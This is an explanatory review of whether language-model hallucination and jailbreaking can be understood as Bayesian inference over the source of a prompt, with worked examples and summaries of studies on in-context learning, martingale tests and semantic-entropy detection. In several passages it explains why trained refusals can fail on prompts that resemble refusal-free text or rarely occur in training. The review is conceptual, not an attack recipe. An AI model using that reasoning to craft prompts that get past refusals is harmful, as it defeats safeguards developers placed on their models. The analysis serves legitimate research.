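# Whether hallucination and jailbreaking in language models follow from an implied posterior over continuations

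## What would it mean for a language model to have a posterior over continuations?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. *Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024) gives the example "The cat sat on the", for which a model gives high probabilities to "mat" and "couch" and a tiny one to "courage". Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. A continuation is any text that the model may produce after a given prompt, and its probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn.

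The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build language models in stages. In pre-training, they train a network on billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model, which only predicts text. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring outputs less likely. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests during post-training.

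Two failures persist after both stages. One is hallucination, a fluent statement presented as fact that is false or has no support. When the model has invented the detail, "fabrication" is more exact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The other failure is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

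Some researchers interpret language models in a way that would explain both hallucination, which happens even to users who want the truth, and jailbreaking, which usually takes a deliberate attempt. In their view, the model's probabilities amount to an inference about what kind of text the prompt belongs to, and the continuation follows from that inference. A question about someone's birthday belongs to a kind of text in which a date comes next, so the model would tend to give a date even if its training data didn't contain the right one. If a prompt resembles text in which nobody refuses anything, a refusal becomes unlikely.

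### Bayes' rule and the mixture formula

Encyclopedias, novels, forum threads and exam papers continue in different ways, and a few opening sentences may not settle which of them one is reading. Call the unknown kind of source c. It is a latent variable, an unobserved fact about a text (its genre, its task, its speaker) that affects what comes next. Write x for the prompt and y for a continuation. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each source once the prompt is known:

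p(c | x) = p(x | c) · p(c) / p(x)

Here p(c) is the prior, the probability of the source before anyone reads the prompt. The likelihood, p(x | c), is how probable the prompt is in text from that source, and p(c | x) is the posterior. The divisor p(x) only makes the posteriors add up to one. To predict the continuation, take what each source would say next and average, with the posteriors as weights:

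p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, x) · p(c | x), summed over every c

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels the two factors "condition on the latent" and "infer latent". Statisticians call the resulting average the posterior predictive, which is exactly what "posterior over continuations" means. It is a distribution over texts, shaped by inference about c.

Suppose a model's training text is 80% reference works and 20% fiction. The prompt ends before a place name, and its wording is five times as likely in fiction as in reference works.

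| Source | Prior | Relative likelihood of the prompt | Posterior | Chance that a real city comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference works | 0.8 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 0.2 | 5 | 0.556 | 0.3 |

Prior times likelihood is 0.8 for reference works and 1.0 for fiction, and dividing each by their total of 1.8 gives posteriors of 0.444 and 0.556. The chance of a real city is then 0.9 × 0.444 + 0.3 × 0.556, or 0.567. In the other 43% of cases, the model just as fluently names something else, perhaps a town that does not exist.

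The same sum is easier to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. The odds of fiction start at 1 to 4, and the prompt multiplies them by 5, giving 5 to 4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: −1.39 + 1.61 = 0.22. A second clue of the same strength, independent of the first once the source is fixed, would add another 1.61, raising the probability of fiction to 0.862 and cutting the chance of a real city to 0.383. Prompts with dozens or hundreds of examples are interesting because each example may count as one more clue.

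### Why training would push a network towards the formula

The argument is that the mixture formula gives the best predictions of text from many sources, so training can favour it without anyone programming Bayes' rule into the model. Pre-training minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. Among the training passages that open with the example prompt, five in nine are fiction, and 56.7% go on to name a real city. A network that assigns a real city a probability of 0.567 has an average loss of 0.684 (in natural logarithms). If it instead keeps the prior mix of 0.78, despite the clue in the prompt, the average loss is 0.797. If it treats every passage as coming from the likelier source, fiction, and assigns 0.3, the average loss is 0.837. The argument holds even though the training text has no labels showing which passages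 are fiction.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) give the general proof in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They compare a network with the best predictor that does not know the source in advance, which is the mixture formula. The network's expected extra loss equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how far apart their distributions are. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions coincide. A network with enough capacity, trained to full convergence, should therefore give predictions indistinguishable from explicit Bayesian ones. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, call the distance that remains in a real trained model the "Bayes gap".

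Genewein and colleagues name limited capacity, limited data, imperfect optimisation, and inputs unlike the training data as four things that could keep a gap between a trained network and the Bayesian ideal. They hold that better models will come closer to that ideal. This claim is reasonable for ordinary text but much weaker for strange prompts, because the divergence weights each prompt by its frequency in training. A network can be badly wrong about a prompt that almost never occurs while barely increasing the divergence, and many jailbreaks are prompts of that sort. The proof also covers only pre-training. Refusals come from post-training, which has a different objective, so the argument does not by itself show that an assistant's refusals follow the formula.

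Genewein and colleagues also ran experiments on a problem small enough to have a known answer. They trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with its own bias, and then searched for short prefixes that would make the network predict one particular coin as well as possible. In theory, a prefix can concentrate the posterior on a single coin that training covered, but it cannot make the network predict as if it faced an even mix of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, because the evidence in a long prefix ends up favouring one bias. The experiments were consistent with this limit. But the best prefixes for the single coin were "soft" ones, strings of numerical vectors that correspond to no token, which beat every prefix of real tokens of the same length. In Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, soft prefixes could even make an untrained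 network predict well. An untrained network has learned no prior, so something besides inference must explain that result.

### The argument of Xie and colleagues

The Bayesian reading began as an explanation of in-context learning, in which examples or instructions in the prompt change a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues first proposed it in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They wanted to explain why a few lines such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", lead GPT-3 to rank "Polish" as the most likely next word, even though hardly any real document reads like that. A biography goes from name to nationality to occupation, not from one person's nationality to the next person's name.

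Xie and colleagues model each training document as the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. A latent "concept" sets the probabilities of these moves and stays the same throughout a document. To predict the later sentences well, a network has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. For their proof, they assume that the network matches the training distribution exactly, and work out what that distribution implies for the odd, list-like prompt.

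Each example provides information about the concept, and each unnatural join between examples introduces some error. If the information exceeds the error, the weight of every wrong concept, relative to the right one, shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. In the limit, only the right concept is left in the average, and the prediction is as accurate as it can be. The examples select a concept the model already had from pre-training, and the proof does not show that they can add a new one.

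To test this, the same researchers built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, drawn in equal shares from five concepts. They trained Transformers on it, and also LSTMs, an older type of network. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt (up to 64) and with the length of each example, as the theory says it should. They then broke the set-up in three ways:

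- With only one concept in the training data, adding examples to the prompt no longer helped.
- With random training data that contained every possible token transition but no concepts, in-context learning failed.
- With prompts from five concepts that were absent from training, it failed as well.

This is good evidence that the mixture structure of the data matters, at least in small networks on data made to fit the theory. Two other GINC results fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, and networks with similar losses on held-out text differed in how well they used their prompts. On the version with a vocabulary of 50, a 16-layer Transformer reached a held-out loss of 1.33 and an in-context accuracy of 84.7%. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but an accuracy of 95.8%. If both networks had closely approximated the exact mixture, they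 would have behaved alike. The most likely explanation, as above, is that list-like prompts are rare in the training distribution, so training loss barely reflects how well a network handles them.

### Other things that go by the name of posterior

In Xie and colleagues' argument, the posterior is over latent variables given a prompt. It changes with every prompt while the weights stay fixed, and it is the one relevant to hallucination and jailbreaks. Researchers also use "posterior" for two different objects, and a result about either of those does not apply to this one.

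One of them arises in reward training. Developers commonly maximise a reward while penalising the model for drifting away from the base model, with a coefficient β that sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best solution has the form of a Bayesian update:

new probability of a text = (base model's probability of it) × exp(reward / β) / Z

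Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The base model acts as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for AI agents. The evidence comes from the developers' reward, not the user's prompt, and the formula includes no hidden fact about the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this account has limits, including that it does not yet explain why reward in such training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the base model.

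Papers use "prior" and "posterior" in different, legitimate ways, which can confuse readers. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), the "prior" is the model's distribution over completions given the prompt, and the "posterior" is a version of it with less weight on risky outputs. Xie and colleagues call the first of these distributions the posterior predictive. Dalal and Misra treat the pretrained model as a whole as the prior, the prompt as the evidence, and the next-token distribution as the posterior.

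The remaining use of "posterior" refers to a distribution over the network's weights. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains that a Bayesian neural network has a distribution over possible weights given the training data, and predicts by averaging over the networks in that distribution. Ordinary training yields a single network. One common method, described in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), treats that network's weights as the most probable point of the distribution and estimates the spread around them. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) instead uses groups of separately trained language models. More training data could reduce uncertainty about the weights, whereas uncertainty about c comes from what the prompt leaves open, and a single network with fixed weights can have plenty of it.

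### How the reading can be empty

The mixture formula is trivially true of any model if the latent variable c is the complete text. The prior is then the probability the model gives to that text, and the likelihood of the prompt is 1 if the text opens with it and 0 if it does not. Applying Bayes' rule removes every text with a different opening and rescales the rest, which gives back the model's original p(y | x). This works for a good language model, a terrible one, or a table of random numbers. As Kalai and colleagues note in a footnote, any distribution over text implies a distribution of completions for every opening it allows.

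*Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) gives a less trivial version, also in a footnote, for prompts made of question-and-answer examples. A language model can only receive a finite number of such pairs, so one can list them all, assign each a probability, and treat the list as the latent variable. The "task" is then just the distribution of its examples. This requires the pairs to be independent of each other given the task, but Jesson and colleagues do not consider the existence of such a variable a strong assumption. But they say it "must be assumed" that a trained model's predictions approximate the posterior predictive of the mixture over tasks.

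Some papers don't separate the two steps. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) assumes the mixture from Xie and colleagues, then presents as a theorem that the model "implicitly computes the posterior". The proof uses Bayes' theorem and conditional independence to show what the posterior would be, but leaves open whether any network computes it. Work on hallucination also often starts by assuming a mixture. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) writes the output as an average over candidate concepts, weighted by the model's "concept belief", and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses a prior over pairs of a key and a task. This is a fine starting point as long as the evidence for the Bayesian reading comes from the measurements and not from the decomposition.

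Claims about posteriors differ in how much they assert. The weakest is that a model's outputs can be written as a mixture, which only redescribes them. Every model's outputs can be written this way, so no experiment could count against the claim, and it cannot explain why one prompt leads to a fabrication and another does not.

A stronger version treats the formula as a model with few parameters. Researchers fix a small set of latent values, estimate their priors and likelihoods from some of the language model's behaviour, and predict behaviour not used in the estimate. The two-source account would fail this test if the prior on fiction had to be 0.2 to fit one batch of prompts and 0.6 to fit the next, because it would be refitted to each batch instead of predicting it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) attempted a test of this kind in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*.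 They fitted a short Bayesian formula to the first 5% of a learning curve on GINC and predicted the remaining 95% more accurately than three rival formulas did. The priors they recovered were roughly uniform, as GINC's true priors are.

The strongest version is that something inside the network tracks the posterior over c, and that the output depends on it in the way the formula gives. Predictive success cannot establish this, since an enormous lookup table of prompts and probabilities would predict just as well. Establishing it would require finding the internal quantity, changing it while keeping the prompt fixed, and checking that the probabilities of the continuations change by the amount the formula gives. In the two-source example, lowering the internal weight on fiction from 0.556 back to 0.2 should raise the probability of a real city from 0.567 to 0.78.

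## Do language models update on their prompts as Bayes' rule requires?

Researchers can check a network against Bayes' rule only where they can calculate the right answer, so most of the evidence comes from toy problems. Suppose a network has trained on draws from two urns that appear equally often in its data. The first urn has 20% red balls and the second has 80%, and the rest are blue. The prompt shows three red balls and one blue. That sequence is 16 times as likely from the second urn, so the second urn's posterior probability is 16/17, and the posterior predictive probability that the next ball is red is 0.765.

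### Small networks come close to the Bayesian answer

Wakayama and Suzuki split a network's error on problems of this sort into two parts:

expected squared error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the best possible prediction from the prompt, which under squared error is the posterior mean. The posterior variance is the error that even a perfect predictor makes, because a few examples leave the task uncertain. If a network predicts 0.70 in the urn problem, its Bayes gap is (0.765 − 0.70)², or 0.0042. The posterior variance is 0.0199, since the balls may have come from the 20% urn. The network's expected squared error in predicting the urn's true share of red balls is the sum of the two, 0.0241. More training can reduce the Bayes gap but not the posterior variance, which only more examples in the prompt can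 reduce.

The identity assumes that every prompt comes from one fixed process, which picks a task type from a finite list, picks a bounded function of that type, and generates examples independently, with random noise in the outputs. It assumes nothing about the network, so it holds for terrible predictors as well as good ones. Despite the paper's title, the identity by itself is therefore no evidence that networks are Bayesian, and that evidence has to come from the size of the gap.

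Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the gap shrinks as the training prompts become longer and more numerous, but only for a simplified Transformer that gives every example equal weight. The order of the examples cannot affect such a network's output, so the proof excludes one of the main ways a real network might fail. They also trained a network with the GPT-2 architecture, which does not have this restriction, on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression problems. A formula using both the number and the length of the training prompts explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas using only one of them explained 3% or less. After enough training, the network's error closely followed that of the exact Bayesian predictor. With a few examples in the prompt, it also came close to the error of a predictor given the task type in advance.

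A network can also be Bayesian with a different prior from the one its training data would suggest. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on urn, linear regression and classification problems. For the urn problem, they created a certain number of urns with random colour mixes and trained each network on balls drawn from them. They then compared each network with two Bayesian predictors, a memorising one whose prior covers only the training urns and a generalising one whose prior covers every possible colour mix. The generalising predictor bases its predictions on the count of each colour in the prompt, plus one.

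After three red balls and one blue, the memorising predictor (with the two urns above) gives a probability of 0.765 that the next ball is red, and the generalising predictor gives 4/6, or 0.667. The difference can be much larger with a longer prompt. If 60 balls out of 100 are red, the odds in favour of the 80% urn are about a trillion to one, so the memorising predictor gives 0.80, while the generalising predictor gives 0.598.

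In most conditions the networks behaved like one or the other. They memorised when the training set held few tasks and generalised when it held many. In between, they generalised at first and went over to memorising with more training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a trade-off between fit and complexity:

log-odds of memorising over generalising = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

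N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. A larger training set means a longer list of urns to store, which counts against memorising, while more training steps count in its favour.

For each kind of problem, they fitted the three constants α, β and γ to part of the results. The weighted average of the two predictors then closely matched the networks' outputs, including in conditions not used for the fit. Across many variations of network and problem, the mean R² was 0.97 for regression, the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the mean agreement was 0.92 for classification. The time before memorising took over also grew faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, as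 the formula implies.

This fit is about as good as a Bayesian model with few parameters can achieve. But the log-odds in the formula depend on the training data, not the prompt, so they are closer to a posterior over weights than to the posterior that matters for hallucination and jailbreaks. Only the two predictors inside the average update on the prompt. The fit also covers only sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave other prompts to future work.

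Some earlier researchers called the generalising predictor non-Bayesian because it isn't the best predictor for a finite set of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues answer that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian if we assume the network has a built-in preference for simple solutions. That seems right, but it means that researchers have to measure a network's prior because they can't infer it from the training data.

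### The martingale test

Nobody can write down a large language model's prior. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) therefore looked for a property that Bayesian predictions must have under any prior.

Their test applies to exchangeable data, which is data whose joint probability doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Flips of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable, because for any given bias the probability of a sequence is a product of one factor per flip, and the product is the same in any order. De Finetti's theorem is the converse. Under mild conditions, any exchangeable sequence can be written as a mixture of independent sequences, with a prior over some latent variable. A predictor that treats the examples as exchangeable is therefore doing Bayesian inference, at least implicitly. If the joint probability it assigns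 changes with their order, it cannot be a Bayesian who takes the examples to be independent draws from one source.

Exchangeability implies the martingale property. Given the same n observed examples, the model's distribution for the next example has to equal its distribution for the example k places ahead:

p(z_(n+1) = z | z_1, …, z_n) = p(z_(n+k) = z | z_1, …, z_n)

To estimate the right-hand side, researchers let the model generate the examples in between, record its next prediction, and average over many such runs. For example, a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees three heads and one tail gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next flip. If the Bayesian generates that flip from its own prediction, it is heads with probability 2/3, which raises the next prediction to 5/7, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 ×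 4/7, which is 2/3 again. If the predictions had moved to 0.80 and 0.60 instead, the average would be 0.733, so the predicted chance of heads would have risen on average without any new data.

Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination", because the model shifts its predictions by querying itself, as if it had created knowledge out of nothing. The term refers to a drift in probabilities, not a false statement presented as fact. To illustrate the harm, they describe a clinical trial of 100 patients that a company stops halfway, using a language model to fill in the other 50. The order of the patients carries no information by design, but a model that isn't exchangeable could still give a different forecast depending on which patient it fills in first.

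The researchers ran three experiments on Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. In each prompt, they told the model that the data were independent draws from one distribution, listed the data, and let the model continue. They then checked whether the drift fell within the 95% range of an explicit Bayesian model.

The first experiment used coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. After observing 50 flips, most models stayed within the range while generating 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they generated 100 more, deviations became more frequent. In a run of 1,000 generated flips, which covered only Llama 2 and Mistral, the models drifted steadily towards 1.

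The second used numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. When the true mean was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even though the generated sequence was only half as long as the observed one. When the mean was 0, the models often seemed to pass at that length. GPT-3.5 had a different problem in that its generated numbers had a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian who accepts that the variance is 1 cannot produce this, because uncertainty about the mean can only add to the spread.

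The third experiment used text records of fever and diagnosis for an invented disease. Falck and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both deviated, again over a short continuation. The property held over short sequences and failed over long ones only in the coin-flip experiment, though people sometimes summarize the whole study that way.

As the number of observed flips grew, Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would. GPT-3.5 was overconfident after few flips and too uncertain after many. A strong prior near the coin's true bias could explain the early overconfidence, but then the later uncertainty should have been small too.

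GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only models in the study with instruction tuning, a form of post-training. The larger GPT-3, which Falck and colleagues consider otherwise similar to GPT-3.5, did better. The comparison includes too few models to be more than suggestive. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* reports a similar result from a task in which the model recommends flights and has to infer the user's preferences. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models did poorly compared with an optimal Bayesian and did not improve as they received more information. If post-training does move models away from Bayesian updating, that weakens any Bayesian account of how jailbreaks overcome trained refusals.

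### How much does a failed test rule out?

One reply is that the test is very strict. Nothing in the Transformer architecture enforces the martingale property, and small errors add up. If a model has an independent 1% chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) notes that even Transformers trained specifically on data with a latent task typically produce sequences that are only approximately exchangeable.

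Falck and colleagues anticipated much of this, so they concentrated on short continuations and discarded outlying runs. The long-run drift on coin flips is therefore fairly weak evidence against approximate Bayesian updating, although random errors alone would not explain why the drift kept going in one direction. The short-run failures on bell-curve numbers and medical records are stronger evidence against it.

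Another reply is that a Bayesian reader of ordinary text may have no reason to treat these lists as exchangeable. Any language model obeys the rules of conditional probability with respect to its own outputs, but the test also requires a symmetry between positions. A list of supposedly random coin flips on the internet might have been made up by a person, and made-up flips are not exchangeable. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the model in Xie and colleagues' proof isn't strictly exchangeable either, though they argue that under its assumptions it behaves much like one that is. A defender of the Bayesian reading can therefore say that the models infer some richer latent variable, but must specify that variable in advance, since otherwise the reading would again fit any model.

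Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, give up the exact claim and ask how much the violations cost. They measure the extra log loss that a model incurs compared with a Bayesian predictor. Suppose the Bayesian answer is 2/3, and a model answers 0.600 when the examples come in one order and 0.733 when they come in another. Its average over the two orders is exactly right, although it is wrong each time. The extra loss is about 0.015 bits per prediction, and all of it comes from the order. Chlon and colleagues prove that the extra loss always splits in this way:

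average extra loss for one ordering = extra loss of the order-averaged prediction + cost of using a single ordering

The last term is never negative, and it is zero if order makes no difference. On prompts with 256 coin flips, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 had total extra losses of 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction, compared with the one bit that a fair flip carries.

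Those figures are small, but after 256 flips almost any sensible method gives nearly the Bayesian answer. Short prompts are more informative. With four examples from a four-symbol alphabet, the smaller model's prediction, averaged over orderings of the examples, was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian one than to the raw frequencies, which give no chance to a symbol that hasn't appeared. So the model gives unseen symbols some probability, as a prior would. Chlon and colleagues could not distinguish its predictions from those of a rule that adds one to each count, but that rule is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior.

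They trace the order effects to positional encoding, the signal that gives a Transformer each token's position in the text. Small networks they trained without it showed practically no order effects on coin flips. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at each example cut the variation between orderings about 21-fold but made its predictions slightly worse.

This reply is a better answer to the complaint about the order of the examples than to the martingale results, because Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed data for each run of their martingale checks and still found drift after averaging over orderings. The reply also has a practical problem, because a user sends one prompt in one order, and whether the model fabricates or refuses depends on its probabilities for that prompt. Chlon and colleagues found small order effects on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where the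 probability of the right answer varied between orderings with a standard deviation of about 0.016. The effects were far larger in Xie and colleagues' synthetic data, so we can't assume they are always harmless.

### Newer models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the martingale test on two newer instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using multiple-choice questions instead of coin flips. The model answered the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in the prompt, and the researchers recorded the exact probability of each option at every step. On a commonsense question, Llama's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off, whereas in the coin-flip tests problems appeared as the sequences got longer. Most of the early drift disappeared when the prompt began with five answers drawn separately from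 the model. Fine-tuning the model to match its own later predictions also reduced the drift.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief but needs a few steps to reach it. Their accuracy figures make that hard to accept. On the benchmark CommonsenseQA, Llama got 78% of questions right when asked directly, 50% when they took its answer from a long run of repeated answers, and 78% again with the five separate answers in the prompt. If the model settles on its real belief, that belief should not be so much less accurate than its first answer, though the unusual prompt may have caused part of the drop. Kim and colleagues also say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and that a stable belief can still be false.

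Both models are small, and the largest models may do better. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues asked base models from five families for priors, likelihoods and posteriors in separate conversations, and compared the models' updates with those that Bayes' rule requires. Larger models were more consistent. But the paper measures consistency by correlation, which can be high even if every update is half the size it should be. The models also had no post-training, so the result is weak evidence about assistants.

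### Prompts that fit none of the training sources

Under Wakayama and Suzuki's theory, the Bayes gap can widen in proportion to the shift in the inputs when prompts differ from the training data. The prompt with 60 red balls out of 100 differs in this way for a network that has seen only the 20% and 80% urns. Neither urn fits the prompt, yet exact Bayesian inference assigns almost all the probability to one of them.

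In small-scale experiments reported in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) found that transformers were less prone than Bayes' rule to collapse onto a single source. The researchers compare this to tempered Bayesian inference, which raises the likelihood to a power below one so that each piece of evidence counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the trillion-to-one odds in the urn example shrink to 16 to 1, and the prediction moves from 0.80 to 0.765. That is still too high for a prompt with 60% red balls, but it is closer, so tempering can help when no source fits.

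Their other, more damaging finding is that transformers could combine rules in new ways on prompts for which the posterior is undefined. For example, if a green ball turns up and neither urn contains green balls, the prompt has a likelihood of zero under both, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. A network still has to assign probabilities to the next ball's colour. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain how transformers combine rules on such prompts.

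The argument depends on the words "only the training data". Wurgaft and colleagues' generalising predictor also goes beyond the tasks in training, and it counts as Bayesian because they add a preference for simplicity. Someone could likewise add a prior over combinations of rules, which would give the new prompts a probability above zero. That prior would be an explanation rather than an ad hoc fix only if it also predicted behaviour that nobody had used to choose it.

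### Which version of the claim survives

Language models do not compute the exact posterior predictive for every prompt, and Chlon and colleagues, who defend the Bayesian reading, agree. The evidence better supports the claim that a Bayesian formula with a few fitted constants predicts a model's behaviour. This claim holds very well for small networks on prompts like their training data, and roughly for large models on simple sequences. It is weakest for instruction-tuned models and for unfamiliar prompts, the conditions under which people jailbreak assistants.

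Chlon and colleagues ran one experiment relevant to whether the network tracks a posterior internally. They found a set of directions in Qwen2.5-7B's activations that encodes the count of symbols so far. Copying this part of the activations from one coin-flip prompt into the processing of another restored about 88% of the difference between the two predictions, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. This is the right kind of intervention for testing whether a model uses an internal posterior, but the quantity here is a count of coin flips, which is useful to many prediction methods, Bayesian or otherwise, and is very different from a posterior over genres or speakers.

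Good predictions cannot fill that gap because, as Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, different posteriors can give the same average prediction. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair predicts heads with probability 0.5, and so does someone split evenly between biases of 0.2 and 0.8. After one head, the first still predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0.68. To tell such cases apart, Aswadi and colleagues reconstruct the posterior of small Transformers, on three stylised families of tasks, from sequences that the network generates itself. In a large language model, the drift that Falck and colleagues found would distort the reconstruction.

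For fabrication and jailbreaks, then, it is reasonable to use Bayes' rule to predict which way a change in the prompt will move the probabilities. Any claim about how far they will move needs measurements on the model and kind of prompt in question.

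## Can a model fabricate confidently while its posterior is correct?

Suppose that a prompt asks for someone's birthday, and that the training data did not contain it. Two unknowns then affect the continuation: the form of the answer and the date itself. Say that questions worded like this one lead to a date 95% of the time in the training text, and to an admission of ignorance the other 5%. Nothing in the prompt or the training data hints at the date, so the model spreads its belief evenly over 365 days. The chance that it states a wrong date is

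0.95 × 364/365 = 0.947

The model outputs some form of "I don't know" in 5% of its answers and the correct date in about one answer in 384. An ideal predictor with the same training data would assign the same probabilities, so the error from the wrong dates is part of the posterior variance, not the Bayes gap.

The model also states the wrong dates confidently, because people who write down a birthday usually know it and rarely hedge. As Kalai and colleagues point out, it would be unnatural to tell someone that you are 1/365 certain of a date. The model correctly infers that such text comes from someone who knows the date, so it writes without hedging even though it lacks that information. A user who sees only one date cannot tell that 364 others were just as likely.

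Either part can change without the other. If admissions of ignorance rose from 5% to 50%, wrong dates would fall to 49.9% of answers, although the model would have learned nothing about the birthday. If the model instead came to give the right date with probability 0.6 whenever it gave a date, wrong dates would fall to 38%, with admissions of ignorance still at 5%.

DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday fit this account. Three dates drawn uniformly from 365 days would all differ 99% of the time, but three drawn uniformly from just 20 favoured dates would also all differ 86% of the time. Getting three different dates is therefore weak evidence that the model's guesses were spread evenly over the year. On the posterior reading, telling the model to answer only if it knew should also have made it less likely to give a date, but the instruction evidently had little effect.

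### Repeated answers should disagree

If a model's belief about a fact is spread evenly over many possible answers, sampling again should usually give a different answer, but only if the software draws tokens at random. Software that always takes the most probable token would give the same arbitrary answer every time.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this kind of disagreement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It is designed to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that are also arbitrary because an irrelevant detail, such as the random seed, can change them. For example, when asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

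Their method samples ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the probability. If the groups are weighted by counts, ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings have the maximum entropy of 2.30. In the birthday example, ten stated dates would all differ 88% of the time, so the entropy would nearly always be close to the maximum.

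Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and mathematical word problems, using chat versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral. They scored each method by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, averaged 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' internal states to predict errors averaged 0.687.

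So wrong answers tend to come from more scattered distributions, even after post-training. The detector still misses many errors, partly because it can't catch a model that consistently repeats a misconception from its training data. It can also raise false alarms. When LLaMA 2 dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the detector counted these as different meanings.

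Scattered answers support only the part of the posterior reading that says the model doesn't know the fact. Any model that lacks a fact and answers anyway will give scattered answers, whether or not its habit of answering comes from inference about the prompt. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. That doesn't follow, because answers can vary from sample to sample while the distribution behind them stays the same, as in the birthday example.

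For the posterior to be correct, the sampled answers must also vary by the right amount. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, checked this by sampling many answers, grouping them by meaning and treating the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where it holds 70% of the samples. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, and found that base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

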